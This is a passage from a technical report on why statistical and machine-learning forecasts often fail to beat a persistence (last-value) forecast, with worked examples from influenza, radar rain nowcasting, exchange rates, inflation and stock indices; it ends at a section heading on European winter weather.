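Without the added data, the models did worse than persistence at every horizon in both seasons, and the gap grew the further ahead they forecast. At four weeks in 2023–24, their RMSE was 2.40 times that of persistence, so their MSE was almost six times as large. With the added data, the models beat persistence at every horizon in both seasons. The one-week result for 2023–24 is a little odd because the outcome was already public when forecasts were due, but 2022–23 has the same pattern without that problem.

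The losses are much larger than p/T suggests. About 65 weeks of usable records preceded the 2022–23 season, so even ten coefficients should have added only about 15 per cent of the noise variance to the one-week-ahead MSE. Instead, the MSE was 46 per cent higher than persistence's. The rule applies when the model has the right form and the past is typical of the future. Here the forecasters also had to choose the form from the data, and Meyer and colleagues note that the choice of lags is unstable with so short a record. The pandemic had also distorted the first seasons of the hospital data.

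The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of more data from that of more typical data. The added seasons were rough estimates from an equation that explained only 52 per cent of the variation in admissions, and they were too low at the peaks. States with more accurate estimates did not get clearly better forecasts. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the added seasons helped by providing the general shape and size of an ordinary flu season, which the short record lacked.

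The number of coefficients can also be a misleading guide to forecast error. Meyer and colleagues used a vector autoregression, which forecasts each state from the recent values of all the states. With 52 series and four lags, each equation has 208 lag coefficients. By the p/T rule, the model should have forecast very badly without the added data, but its RMSE in 2022–23 was between 0.94 and 1.06 times that of persistence. The fitting procedure penalized large coefficients, which limited the error that most of the 208 added.

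### A wrong starting point

As the horizon shrinks to zero, so does the error of persistence, because the forecast is the latest reading. A model that has to estimate the current value from its inputs may start with an error, and a short horizon leaves little time for better predictions of change to offset it.

Radar forecasts of rain over Mumbai are an example. Sunil, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net*, trained a neural network to turn the latest radar scan into twelve maps of future echoes, 7.5 minutes apart. Echo strength is measured in dBZ, a logarithmic scale on which heavier rain usually has higher values. On test data the errors were:

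| Minutes ahead | RMSE of the network (dBZ) | RMSE of persistence (dBZ) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 3.41 | 2.32 |
| 31 | 4.28 | 4.31 |
| 54 | 4.42 | 4.80 |
| 85 | 4.75 | 5.46 |

Between the first and last rows, the network's MSE rose by about 11 (from 11.6 to 22.5), while persistence's rose by more than 24 (from 5.4 to 29.8). The network was therefore much better at predicting how the echoes would change. It lost at 7.5 minutes because its error was already so large at the start that its first map matched the next scan less closely than the input scan did.

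In the data Sunil and colleagues used, a learned model could probably have beaten persistence even at the first step. They regard the early loss as expected, on the grounds that no learned model can improve on persistence before storms have had time to evolve. But persistence had an RMSE of 2.32 after 7.5 minutes, so there was some error to remove, even if part of it was measurement noise. The correlation between persistence and the outcome was 0.897. If successive scans have about the same mean and spread, damped persistence would have an MSE about 5 per cent lower than persistence, and an RMSE of roughly 2.25. Damped persistence is a learned model with a single coefficient, which months of radar scans are enough to estimate.

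The ARIMA models with added data also beat persistence at their first step, with an RMSE about 15 per cent lower. That step is a week of influenza, which is very different from 7.5 minutes of rain, so the result doesn't show how large a gain is possible on radar. But it does show that a model can beat persistence at the first step, even though a short horizon limits how much it can gain.

More likely, the network blurred the scan. Eight minutes ahead, its maps had less fine detail than the observed ones. The network compresses its input in two stages and then rebuilds a full map, with side connections that are meant to preserve detail. Blurring can help an hour ahead, when nobody can say exactly where a small, intense cell will be, because spreading the cell out lowers the expected squared error. But at 7.5 minutes most cells are still close to where they were, so blurring them adds error.

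The network also received only one scan, so it could not compare scans to see how the echoes were moving. It did have Doppler velocities, but these measure only motion towards or away from the radar.

A forecaster could avoid the early loss by issuing the persistence forecast for the first half hour and the network's maps after that. A weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on the horizon, would make the switch gradual and might beat both.

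### A shift in the mean

Even a model with perfect coefficients can lose if the series changes after fitting. Suppose φ is 0.5, the noise variance is 1, and the forecaster knows both φ and the mean exactly. The mean then jumps by 4, or four standard deviations of the noise, and the whole series jumps with it.

Both forecasts miss the jump. One step later, persistence starts from the new level, and its error returns to its usual size. The model still pulls its forecast halfway towards the old mean, so the forecast is too low by (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2 on average. The model's MSE is 2² + 1 = 5 and stays there until someone re-estimates the mean.

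| Forecast | MSE before the jump | At the jump | One step later | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the old mean | 1 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Persistence | 1.33 | 17.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Differenced model | 2 | 18 | 6 | 2 |

Once a jump in the mean is over, persistence beats the old model at every horizon if the mean has moved by more than one standard deviation of the series, σ, and loses at every horizon if it has moved by less. If the mean moves by d, the old model's forecast for h steps ahead is off by (1 − φ^h) × d on average, which adds (1 − φ^h)²d² to its MSE. Without a jump, persistence has an MSE higher than the model's by σ²(1 − φ^h)². These two amounts are equal when d = σ. In the example, σ is 1.15, so a jump of 4 is well above the threshold.

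Whether persistence is the better choice depends on how often such jumps occur and how quickly the forecaster reacts. In ordinary times, the MSE of persistence is 0.33 higher than the model's. If the forecaster takes ten steps to correct the model after each jump, the two forecasts have the same average MSE when a jump comes once every 120 steps, and persistence is better when jumps are more frequent.

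Routine re-estimation may be too slow. If the forecaster averages 100 old observations and 10 new ones, the estimated mean moves by only 0.36 units of the 4-unit shift. Using only recent data is faster, but it makes T small, which brings back the estimation error described at the beginning of this section.

If the series takes several steps to reach its new mean, persistence takes longer to recover. For example, if the series closes half of the remaining distance at each step, the MSE of persistence is 5.33 at first, then 2.33 and then 1.58, while the old model's MSE stays at 5.

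Economists know this problem from equilibrium-correction models, which assume that a quantity tends to return to a long-run level or a long-run relationship with other quantities. The autoregression above is a very simple example. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, Clements and Hendry showed in the late 1990s that forecasts from such models are not robust to abrupt changes in the equilibrium. The models keep forecasting a return to the old equilibrium.

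One repair, which Hendry proposed in 2006, is to difference the model after estimating it. In the example, that means forecasting the next change as φ times the last change:

forecast of y(t + 1) = y(t) + 0.5 × (y(t) − y(t − 1)).

The old mean is no longer in the formula, so it can't cause errors. But the forecast now extrapolates part of the last random shock, which doubles the MSE in ordinary times from 1 to 2. It also extrapolates the jump, so it needs two steps to recover. Plain persistence is better here both before and after the jump. *Forecasting* notes that several repairs of this kind reduce the model to a naive forecast, which is often hard to beat.

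### Low bias is not low error

The average error of persistence over P one-step forecasts is the last value minus the first, divided by P (see the first section). In the example with a jump of 4, the average error over 100 forecasts is about 0.04. If the jump comes halfway through and nobody corrects the model, its average error is about 1.

In *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, Lunsford and West tested how much this matters when the mean does not shift. They simulated 1,000 stationary series with a first-order autocorrelation of about 0.45 and made 108 one-step forecasts of each. Persistence had a smaller average error than the true model with its true coefficients in 95 per cent of the series. Its average error was typically a fifth as large. But persistence had a higher RMSE in all 1,000 series, usually by about 20 per cent.

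They found much the same in quarterly US data for 1996 to 2022, covering consumer price inflation and growth in output per person, labour productivity and the money supply. They forecast each series' average over the next 1 to 40 quarters and compared persistence with an autoregression on two lags. Persistence had the smaller average error in 84 per cent of 96 comparisons, but the smaller RMSE in only one.

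That one case was output growth a quarter ahead, when the test period included the pandemic and the forecaster estimated the model from only the latest 48 quarters. The model won when it was estimated from all the data since 1984, and also when the test stopped in 2019. The extreme quarters of 2020 probably distorted the coefficients estimated from the shorter record, which would make the loss a result of estimation error.

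Low bias is valuable mainly when the alternative is a model that has gone badly and lastingly wrong, as after the jump above.

### Training for another goal

Many models forecast several horizons at once and are trained to minimize the average error across them. Errors are usually larger at long horizons, so those horizons dominate the average. In the Mumbai test, persistence had an MSE of 5.4 at 7.5 minutes and 29.8 at 85 minutes. Cutting the 85-minute error by a fifth would lower the average more than eliminating the 7.5-minute error entirely.

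This matters only when the horizons share coefficients, because otherwise the model can treat each one separately. For example, a forecaster of the earlier autoregression, with φ = 0.95 and variance 1, might have to keep the same fraction of the last departure from the mean at every horizon from 1 to 12. The fraction that minimizes the average MSE is then 0.73, the average of the twelve autocorrelations.

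| | 1 step ahead | 12 steps ahead | Average over 1 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE with the shared fraction | 0.147 | 0.743 | 0.470 |
| MSE of persistence | 0.100 | 0.919 | 0.544 |

The shared fraction beats persistence by 14 per cent on average, but it is 47 per cent worse one step ahead and only starts to beat persistence at three steps. The forecaster knows the series perfectly, so there is no estimation error and no shift, and the early loss comes entirely from the choice of goal.

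Short horizons get more weight if the MSE at each horizon is divided by the MSE of persistence before averaging. The best single fraction for all horizons is then 0.82, and the loss at one step falls to 14 per cent. Only using a separate fraction for each horizon removes the loss.

The Mumbai network was trained to minimize squared errors averaged over all twelve maps, with errors in strong echoes counted up to two and a half times as heavily as errors in weak ones. Training also rewarded structural similarity to the observed map and predicting the right areas above certain thresholds. These are sensible aims for flood warnings, but the RMSE used to compare the network with persistence weighted all echoes equally, so the network was judged on a measure it had not been trained for. It is unclear how much this explains why the network lost to persistence early in the forecast, since its design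 could also have caused the blurring.

In the influenza study, Meyer and colleagues tuned another type of model on all horizons together: LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. In 2023–24, the best of three versions had an RMSE 0.97 times that of persistence at one week and 0.70 times at four weeks. For ARIMA with added data, the ratio was 0.86 at both horizons. Training for average accuracy across horizons would be expected to produce this difference, although the two types of model differ in many other ways. Meyer and colleagues consider tuning on all horizons together essential for stable forecasts, and losing some accuracy at one week may have been worthwhile for a hospital planning a month ahead.

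### Forecasting the change

A common remedy for several of these problems is to train the model on the change from the last value, and then add its output to that value:

forecast of y(t + h) = y(t) + predicted change.

If a model predicts the change from the last value, an output of zero gives persistence. When training penalizes large coefficients or large outputs, a model that finds no pattern will then end up close to persistence instead of close to some arbitrary level. A neural network that forecasts radar scans this way would have to produce only the differences from the last scan, not the whole scan. After a shift in the mean, the forecast starts from the new level.

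For ordinary least squares, though, the remedy changes nothing if the latest value is already among the inputs, because subtracting that value from the target only lowers its coefficient by 1. The autoregression with φ = 0.95 becomes a forecast that the series will lose 5 per cent of its departure from the mean. This is the same forecast, with the same estimation error and the same reliance on the old mean after a shift. Likewise, the shared fraction of 0.73 becomes a shared loss of 0.27, and the forecast is still 47 per cent worse than persistence at one step.

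To get rid of the old mean, the forecaster has to leave the level out of the inputs, as the differenced model does. This protects the forecast against a shift in the mean, but it loses any accuracy that could be gained in ordinary times from the series' tendency to return to its mean. Hansen's results also show that each lag in a model of changes still adds the usual estimation error.

There is an exact condition for a win. Write D for the actual change and G for the predicted one. The MSE of the forecast is the average of (D − G)², and that of persistence is the average of D². Expanding the square shows that the forecast beats persistence only if

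average of D × G > ½ × average of G².

A model beats persistence, roughly, when the actual changes are in the predicted direction and more than half as large as predicted. Suppose a model predicts rises and falls of 10, and the series then moves by 4 on average in the predicted direction. The pattern behind the predictions is real, but the model still loses to persistence because 4 is less than half of 10. Halving its predictions to 5 would make it win. When changes are mostly noise, a model fitted to a short record can easily predict changes that are too large by this much.

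Shrinking the predicted changes therefore often helps, and Hansen tested a way to use the data to choose the amount of shrinkage. He averaged the forecast of the full autoregression with that of a version restricted to changes. The weight on the full model is 1 − 2/F if F is above 2 and zero otherwise, where F measures how much worse the restricted version fits the past. This average had a lower expected error than the full model at every value of T(1 − φ) that Hansen examined, from 0 to 20. At 20, the error due to estimation was still about 15 per cent lower.

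Testing whether the series is a random walk, and then using only one of the two versions, worked much less well. It helped when the series was very close to a random walk, but over most of the range it did worse than always using the full model. Even the averaged forecast may not beat persistence, and on a random walk without drift it cannot do so on average.

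## Prices and exchange rates, where the last value is hard to improve on

Traded prices behave much like random walks, so even a good model can improve only slightly on persistence, and errors in its coefficients can easily cancel that improvement. One reason prices behave this way is that if many traders knew a share would be worth more tomorrow, they would buy it today and push the price up until the expected gain had gone.

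### The efficient-market argument

Paul Samuelson and Eugene Fama developed this idea into the efficient-market hypothesis between 1965 and 1970. As an argument for persistence, its simplest version has three premises:

1. The price already reflects everything traders know about the asset's value.
2. News is whatever traders did not know, so nobody can predict whether it will raise or lower the price.
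3. Traders require no reward for holding the asset, so today's price equals the price they expect tomorrow.

If all three hold, the expected change is zero, and no forecast based on known information has a lower mean squared error (MSE) than the last price.

Prices can't reflect everything if information is costly, because nobody would pay for research if the price already contained the results. Economists call this the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. Prices must leave some profit for the people who do the research. Past prices may contain usable information too. Sitaula and Opitz (2026) note in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* that economists have documented momentum in share prices, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well.

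News is unpredictable almost by definition, but what counts as news depends on what people already know. A statistician who finds a pattern in old prices may have found something that traders at the time did not know. Also, even if the direction of tomorrow's price change is unpredictable, its size is partly predictable, because large moves tend to follow large moves. This helps a forecaster set the range around a persistence forecast but does not improve its central value.

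Traders do require a reward for holding most assets. Investors could earn interest instead of buying shares, which are risky, so they buy shares only if they expect a higher return. Suppose they expect a share index to rise by 7 per cent a year, or 0.028 per cent per trading day, and daily changes have a standard deviation of 1 per cent. By the trend formula given earlier, the trend accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of persistence's MSE one day ahead, but 16 per cent a year ahead. A forecaster would have to know the trend to remove that 16 per cent, and an estimate from five years of data would on average add about as much error as it removed.

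For currencies, the reward is the difference in interest rates. If one-year interest rates are 5 per cent on dollars and 2 per cent on yen, traders who ignore risk will hold both only if they expect the dollar to lose about 3 per cent against the yen. The simple efficient-market model therefore implies that exchange rates do not follow a random walk, as Engel and West (2004) note in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*. A risk premium could offset the 3 per cent. But nobody can observe risk premiums directly, and an economist free to choose them can reconcile market efficiency with almost any predictable pattern.

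### Exchange rates in the 1970s

In *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) summarize and extend the best-known test of persistence on a traded price, which they had published the same year. They forecast the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, the British pound, the yen and a trade-weighted average of currencies, from 1 to 12 months ahead. They compared persistence with three economic models that all used differences between countries in money supply, output and interest rates to explain the exchange rate. Two of the models also included expected inflation, and one of those two included trade balances as well.

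At each forecast origin, Meese and Rogoff estimated the models from the data available up to then. They then gave the models the actual later values of the explanatory variables, which a real forecaster would not have. A forecast for June, for example, could use June's interest rates and money supply. Persistence still did as well as any of these models, and as well as purely statistical models, including a vector autoregression and the drift forecast.

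Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, notes that the test showed persistence was no worse than the models but did not prove it was better. The root mean squared error (RMSE) of persistence was almost never larger than that of the models.

Since the models had the true future inputs, the fault had to lie in the equations or their estimated coefficients. Exchange rates had been floating for less than ten years, so the estimates could plausibly have been poor. Meese and Rogoff checked this by taking the coefficients from theory and earlier studies, over a wide range of values, and estimating only the intercept. The models still did poorly up to 12 months ahead, so estimation error in the coefficients can't be the whole explanation. The equations themselves were probably wrong or unstable.

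Supplying the true inputs has a weakness of its own, which Engel, Mark and West raise in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*. Suppose a model explains the exchange rate s by a variable x and an error u, so that s = x + u. One can also write it as

s = ⅔ × s + ⅓ × (x + u).

Putting in the actual values of s and x then cuts the error to a third, because two thirds of the exchange rate is being explained by the exchange rate itself. Rogoff replies that nearly all studies avoid this trap and that it is no reason to give up such tests. That seems right for this crude version, though including a forward exchange rate among the inputs would have almost the same effect and be harder to notice.

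Persistence also beat the forward rate, the price at which traders agree today to exchange currencies on a later date. The forward rate differs from the current rate by the difference in interest rates, which makes it the simple efficient-market model's forecast for currencies. The success of persistence is therefore evidence against that model.

### Why a random walk does not prove efficiency

A model can fail to beat persistence because of estimation error or a shift in the mean, as the previous section explained, and neither has anything to do with market efficiency. Engel and West found another reason. In many theories, an exchange rate depends partly on present conditions and partly on what traders expect it to be next period:

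s(t) = (1 − b) × m(t) + b × (expected value of s(t + 1)).

Here s is the logarithm of the exchange rate and m is a fundamental, such as the logarithm of one country's money supply relative to another's. The discount factor b, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. Suppose each change in m is a fraction φ of the previous change plus a new shock. The solution is then

change in s = (φ(1 − b) × last change in m + new shock) / (1 − bφ).

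Only the first term is predictable, and it shrinks to nothing as b approaches 1. With φ = 0.5, a quarter of the variance of changes in the fundamental is predictable, but much less of the variance of changes in the exchange rate:

| Discount factor b | Share of a shock's final effect that reaches the exchange rate at once | Predictable share of the variance of exchange-rate changes |
|---|---|---|
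| 0.5 | 67% | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 0.33% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.003% |

When b is close to 1, the exchange rate depends mostly on the distant future, so traders move it almost all the way to its new level as soon as a shock arrives. Engel and West calculate how many observations it would take to detect the remaining autocorrelation in exchange-rate changes. The number rises from about 55 at b = 0.5, or 14 years of quarterly data, to about 1,600 at b = 0.9, or 400 years.

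In this model, traders are equally rational and the market is equally efficient whatever the value of b. However, a forecaster could beat persistence when b is 0.5 and has almost no chance when b is 0.99.

Persistence can also be hard to beat when traders are wrong. Engel and West allow for a gap between the exchange-rate change that traders expect and the change that interest rates imply, which they interpret as a risk premium or an error in expectations. If shocks to this gap are permanent and b is close to 1, those shocks dominate, and the exchange rate is again nearly a random walk. *Accounting for Exchange Rate Variability in Present-Value Models* treats a high discount factor and unobserved drivers of this kind as compatible explanations.

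Engel and West consider a discount factor near 1 realistic, but they did not estimate a particular model to confirm that it produces the random walk. Instead, they tested whether exchange rates help predict fundamentals, as they should if they reflect expectations about those fundamentals. They found some evidence of a modest link in quarterly data from 1974 to 2001 for the dollar against the currencies of the other six G7 countries.

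Rogoff points out that a high discount factor can explain why today's fundamentals do not predict the exchange rate, but not why Meese and Rogoff's models still fit badly when given the later fundamentals and interest rates that already reflected expectations. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Closing a Two-Country Model*, a later paper, argues that in a complete two-country model, a discount factor of 1 implies joint movements of exchange rates and fundamentals that do not match the data.

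### Longer horizons and newer data

Meese and Rogoff found that the advantage of persistence faded as the horizon approached 12 months. Beyond two years, their models appeared to do better than persistence for a wide range of coefficients, though nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time because they used later data. The pattern makes sense, since other variables had more influence at long horizons. In a vector autoregression for the dollar and the mark, shocks to the exchange rate itself accounted for 79 per cent of the error variance one month ahead and 48 per cent three years ahead (94 and 60 per cent with the variables in another order).

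The formulas in this report show why short horizons are so difficult. Rogoff cites evidence that shocks to the real exchange rate, which adjusts for price levels, lose half their size in two to four years. If the half-life is three years, the autocorrelation is 0.98 at one month, 0.79 at one year and 0.5 at three years, so damped persistence can reduce the MSE of persistence by at most 1 per cent, 10 per cent and 25 per cent at those horizons. By the rough break-even rule, a model with two estimated coefficients would need about 208 months of data to match persistence one month ahead, but Meese and Rogoff had only 100.

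Later economists, including Engel and colleagues, used more data and pooled several countries. By Rogoff's reading, Engel and colleagues found forecasting power at very long horizons but not at short ones. Their models also looked better against the drift forecast than against plain persistence, which is harder to beat for exchange rates. Rogoff suspects a currency's average trend is as unstable as the models' coefficients. He described the evidence for the models as a glass "10 percent full".

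He also names the currencies of Australia, New Zealand and Canada as an exception. They move closely with the world prices of the commodities those countries export, even in tests on new data. But the currencies and commodity prices move in the same period, so the link helps a forecaster only if commodity prices are predictable.

Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual (2005) tested newer models in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties* and found that none consistently beat the random walk on mean squared error. Some predicted the direction of change significantly better. Models that worked for one currency in one period often failed in another period.

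A model can predict direction better than chance and still lower the MSE very little. Suppose changes are normally distributed and a forecaster calls the direction correctly 55 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the move. The best adjustment is to add or subtract a tenth of the average move from the last value, depending on the predicted direction, which lowers the MSE by only 0.6 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy, the best adjustment lowers it by 2.5 per cent. A forecaster who adds or subtracts a full average move each time makes the MSE worse unless the direction is right more than 75 per cent of the time. Zhang (2024), in *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast*, tested such adjustments on artificial random walks and found significant improvements at accuracies only slightly above 50 per cent. However, Zhang generated the direction forecasts at chosen levels of accuracy, and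 real forecasts that accurate are hard to find.

Economic models now explain exchange rates much better than they did. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, report that a standard model fitted the dollar poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s, but that the fit has improved almost continuously since then. They credit better monetary policy, especially inflation targeting. However, the model explains exchange rate movements using data from the same period, so a good fit doesn't show that it can forecast them.

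Forecasts have not improved in the same way. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025) still treats the random walk without drift as the toughest benchmark for exchange rates. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), combinations of machine-learning models were slightly less accurate than the random walk for the Canadian dollar, one of Rogoff's exceptions. On this evidence, the 1983 result still holds for major currencies at short horizons.

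### Inflation and a better naive forecast

In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian reported a similar result for US inflation. They tested Phillips curves, equations that relate inflation to unemployment, on the years since 1984 and found that they forecast inflation over the coming year no better than a naive forecast did.

Their naive forecast was not persistence in the strict sense. It repeated average inflation over the past year instead of the latest monthly or quarterly figure. That makes a large difference when single readings are noisy. Suppose quarterly inflation consists of a slow-moving trend plus noise with a variance of 1, and the trend's quarterly changes have a variance of 0.1. As forecasts of average inflation over the next four quarters, the two rules have these errors:

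| Forecast | MSE |
|---|---|
| Last quarter's inflation | 1.44 |
| Average of the past four quarters | 0.78 |

A Phillips curve could therefore beat the latest reading comfortably and still lose to Atkeson and Ohanian's forecast. The period they studied also matters, because inflation was low and steady for most of it, which left little to predict. James Stock and Mark Watson later found that Phillips curves had done relatively better before 1984.

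Averaging prices usually makes a naive forecast of a traded price worse, because the average includes older prices that the market has already moved away from. The section on choosing the reference forecast covers a dispute about forecasts of monthly oil prices that centres on this problem.

### Recent tests with machine learning

The US Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) warns that a forecasting method that excels at predicting electricity demand or retail sales may do badly on bond yields or exchange rates.

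*Mind the naive forecast!* (2025) compared eight methods with persistence, from standard statistical models to neural networks. No method consistently beat persistence on exchange rates and stock prices, and the machine-learning models deteriorated more than the statistical ones on highly volatile series. On price indices, many of the methods beat it by a significant margin. Repeating the last level of a price index amounts to forecasting zero inflation, which is usually too low because price indices mostly rise. If the paper used that baseline, it was far easier to beat than Atkeson and Ohanian's.

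Sitaula and Opitz forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their inputs were the latest close, indicators computed from past prices, and economic data such as interest rates and unemployment. They trained five linear models and 24 neural network designs on data from 2006 to September 2021, and tested them on the 966 trading days up to July 2025. Training a network involves chance, so they trained each design 30 times.

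Persistence had an RMSE of 53.16 index points. The linear models had RMSEs between 54.63 and 55.19, and the best network design averaged 53.97. Averaging the forecasts of ten copies of that network lowered the RMSE to 53.71. This was still higher than persistence's, but the difference was not statistically significant (a later section explains the test).

The linear models lost to persistence by more than estimation error can easily explain. Under the rule from the previous section, ten coefficients fitted to about 3,840 days of data should give an excess MSE of about 0.3 per cent, but ordinary least squares had an excess of 6.4 per cent. A more likely cause is that Sitaula and Opitz fitted the models once, to index levels, and then used them for almost four years while the index rose far above most of the levels in the training data. Persistence started from the new level every day. A model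 of daily changes, re-estimated regularly, might have come closer to a tie. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this common way of building models than evidence about how predictable the market is.

Sitaula and Opitz also explain how earlier studies could report much smaller errors on the same task. Some researchers smooth the test prices before scoring, which removes many of the small daily moves that are hardest to forecast. They estimate that this can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 points. Reporting only the best of many training runs can lower it by another 1 to 3. Together, these practices can turn a properly measured RMSE of about 55 into a published figure of about 34, and readers can't tell that anything is wrong without a persistence forecast scored in the same way.

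Second-hand electronics are a useful contrast, because no organized market bids away predictable changes in their prices. Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics*, collected about 11.8 million Polish listings from January 2022 to March 2025 and turned them into daily price series, most of them for particular models of phone and laptop. They compared ten forecasting models with persistence. The table gives the average percentage error over all days up to the horizon:

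| Horizon | Persistence | Best statistical model | N-BEATS (a neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.72% | 0.73% | 0.72% |
| 30 days | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 180 days | 9.4% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| 365 days | 17.5% | 14.9% | 8.5% |

The near tie at one day comes partly from how Buczyński and colleagues prepared the data. They replaced each day's price with the average of the latest 30 days. From one day to the next, that average changes by only a thirtieth of the difference between the new price and the one that drops out, so persistence is bound to look accurate.

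Persistence isn't necessarily hard to beat on a smoothed series, however. A forecaster with the unsmoothed prices already knows the price that is about to drop out of the smoothing window. If daily prices scatter independently around a steady level, using that price could cut the MSE of persistence almost in half. The models received only the smoothed series.

Used phones and laptops lose value over a year, so repeating the last price gives forecasts that are too high. N-BEATS extrapolated the decline well, but most of the other networks did not. TFT had almost the same errors as persistence at every horizon, so it was in effect repeating the last value. The LSTM's one-year forecasts were off by about 37 per cent on average. The comparison did not include a drift forecast, which would show how much of N-BEATS's advantage comes from projecting a general fall in prices. The one-year figures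 also come from a few overlapping periods in a record of little more than three years.

### Professional analysts

Banks and research firms publish forecasts of where share indices, interest rates and currencies will be in three or twelve months. *Dumb Alpha* (CFA Institute, 2015), an article by the investment strategist Joachim Klement, summarizes studies by Markus Spiwoks and colleagues that compared such forecasts with a forecast of no change. None of the published forecasts for the four countries they examined was more accurate than the no-change forecast. Consensus forecasts were more accurate than those of most individual analysts. In a study of US interest rates, about 90 per cent of individual forecasts were worse than the consensus.

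Klement also reports that about 98 per cent of the interest-rate forecasts were more closely correlated with rates on the day of the forecast than with rates on the target date. He takes this to mean that the forecasts reflected the present more than the future, but the best possible forecast of a random walk is its present value, so even ideal forecasts would be perfectly correlated with the present. The analysts' problem was that their departures from the current rate did not improve their forecasts.

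Professional forecasters do better with quantities that nobody trades. In Zarnowitz's figures for US industrial production, they beat persistence even when the persistence forecast started from November's data. A coming rise in production can remain predictable for months, because there is no price for traders to bid up in advance.

### The illusion of accuracy

A forecast of a price level can look excellent when it does nothing but copy yesterday's price. The usual measure of fit, R², is

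R² = 1 − MSE / (variance of the outcomes).

A high R² on a price level mostly reflects how long the test lasted. Over a long period, a price wanders far from its average, so its variance is large compared with one day's change. For a random walk observed over n days, the variance is about n/6 times the mean squared daily change, which gives persistence an R² of about 1 − 6/n. That is 0.994 over 966 days, but would be 0.88 over 50 days with the same forecast and kind of series.

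In the S&P 500 test, the correlation between persistence and the outcome was 0.9973, and for every linear model it was 0.9971. With the MSE formula for persistence, this implies that the index had a standard deviation of about 720 points over the test period. The R² of each forecast follows from that:

| Forecast | RMSE (points) | R² for the level | R² for the daily change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | 0.995 | 0 |
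| Best network design | 53.97 | 0.994 | −0.03 |
| Best linear model | 54.63 | 0.994 | −0.06 |
| A forecast with twice persistence's RMSE | 106.32 | 0.978 | −3 |

Even a forecast with twice the error of persistence would have an R² of 0.98 for the level, which many readers would take to mean that the model is very good. KDnuggets' *How (not) to use Machine Learning for time series forecasting* (2019) warns that someone could put such a model into production even though it has no predictive power.

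The last column measures the same forecasts against the daily changes, which means subtracting yesterday's price from both the forecast and the outcome. The errors stay the same because the subtraction cancels, but the mean squared change replaces the variance in the formula. Persistence scores zero because it forecasts no change, and any forecast that does worse than persistence has a negative score.

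A chart of price levels can mislead in the same way, because the one-day lag is hard to see (see the first section). Plotting the predicted changes against the actual ones avoids this problem, because a model that copies yesterday's price shows up as a flat line at zero, however much the price moved.

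## The horizon at which models overtake persistence

The crossover horizon is the horizon at which a model's error first falls below that of persistence. In the Mumbai radar test, it was about half an hour. A model that starts out less accurate than persistence can overtake it only if persistence loses accuracy faster as the horizon grows, which is common but not guaranteed. In epidemic forecasting, many models fail to overtake persistence even four weeks ahead, and some fall further behind with each additional week of lead time.

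### What sets the crossover horizon

Over short horizons, straight lines often describe both errors well enough. Suppose the mean squared error (MSE) of persistence rises by p per step, while the model's MSE starts at m and rises by g per step:

MSE of persistence = p × h,

MSE of the model = m + g × h.

The two are equal at

crossover horizon = m / (p − g).

The rate p depends on how fast the system's correlation with its present state decays. If the decay is exponential with a time constant of τ steps, p is roughly 2σ²/τ, so doubling τ halves p. The starting error m is large when the model has to estimate the current state instead of taking it from the latest observation. The rate g is how fast the model's error grows with the horizon.

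| Case | p per day | m | g per day | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 20 | 4 | 1.25 days |
| Half the starting error | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.6 days |
| Model error grows half as fast | 20 | 20 | 2 | 1.1 days |
| System forgets half as fast | 10 | 20 | 4 | 3.3 days |
| Model error grows as fast as persistence's | 20 | 20 | 20 | none |

Halving the starting error brings the crossover forward much more than halving the growth rate does, because the model's error has little time to grow before the crossover. At ten days, however, the model with slower growth has the lower MSE, 40 compared with 50 for the model with the smaller starting error. An early crossover therefore doesn't guarantee good long-range forecasts.

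A model with no starting error beats persistence from the first step, as damped persistence does on a stationary series. For a smooth series, persistence error grows with the square of the horizon, so if the model's error stays roughly constant, halving the model's error makes the crossover only 30 per cent earlier.

When the two lines are nearly parallel, the crossover is hard to locate. If the difference between the two MSEs is uncertain by 4 units, the crossover is uncertain by a quarter of a day when p − g = 16, but by four days when p − g = 1.

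### Rivers with short and long memories

River flow shows how much the system's memory matters. The simplest model of a catchment, the land that drains into a river, is a leaking tank whose outflow is proportional to the water stored in it. Without rain, the flow shrinks by a factor of e^(−h/k) over h days, where k is the storage time. If rain arrives at random, the same expression gives the autocorrelation:

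ρ(h) = e^(−h/k).

Storage time might be 2 days in a steep, rocky catchment and 50 days in one fed by groundwater. A model that calculates the flow from rainfall alone might have an MSE of 0.2σ² at every horizon.

| | Storage time 2 days | Storage time 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation after one day | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| MSE of persistence after one day | 0.79σ² | 0.04σ² |
| Crossover horizon | 5 hours | 5.3 days |

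The rainfall model is equally accurate on both rivers, but it overtakes persistence within hours on one and only after five days on the other. Correcting the model with the latest gauge reading would remove most of its starting error and could let it overtake persistence almost immediately on both rivers.

Real catchments usually have a fast store near the surface and a slow one underground, so persistence does well in dry spells and badly in storms. A single crossover horizon for the whole year averages over both conditions.

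### European winter weather

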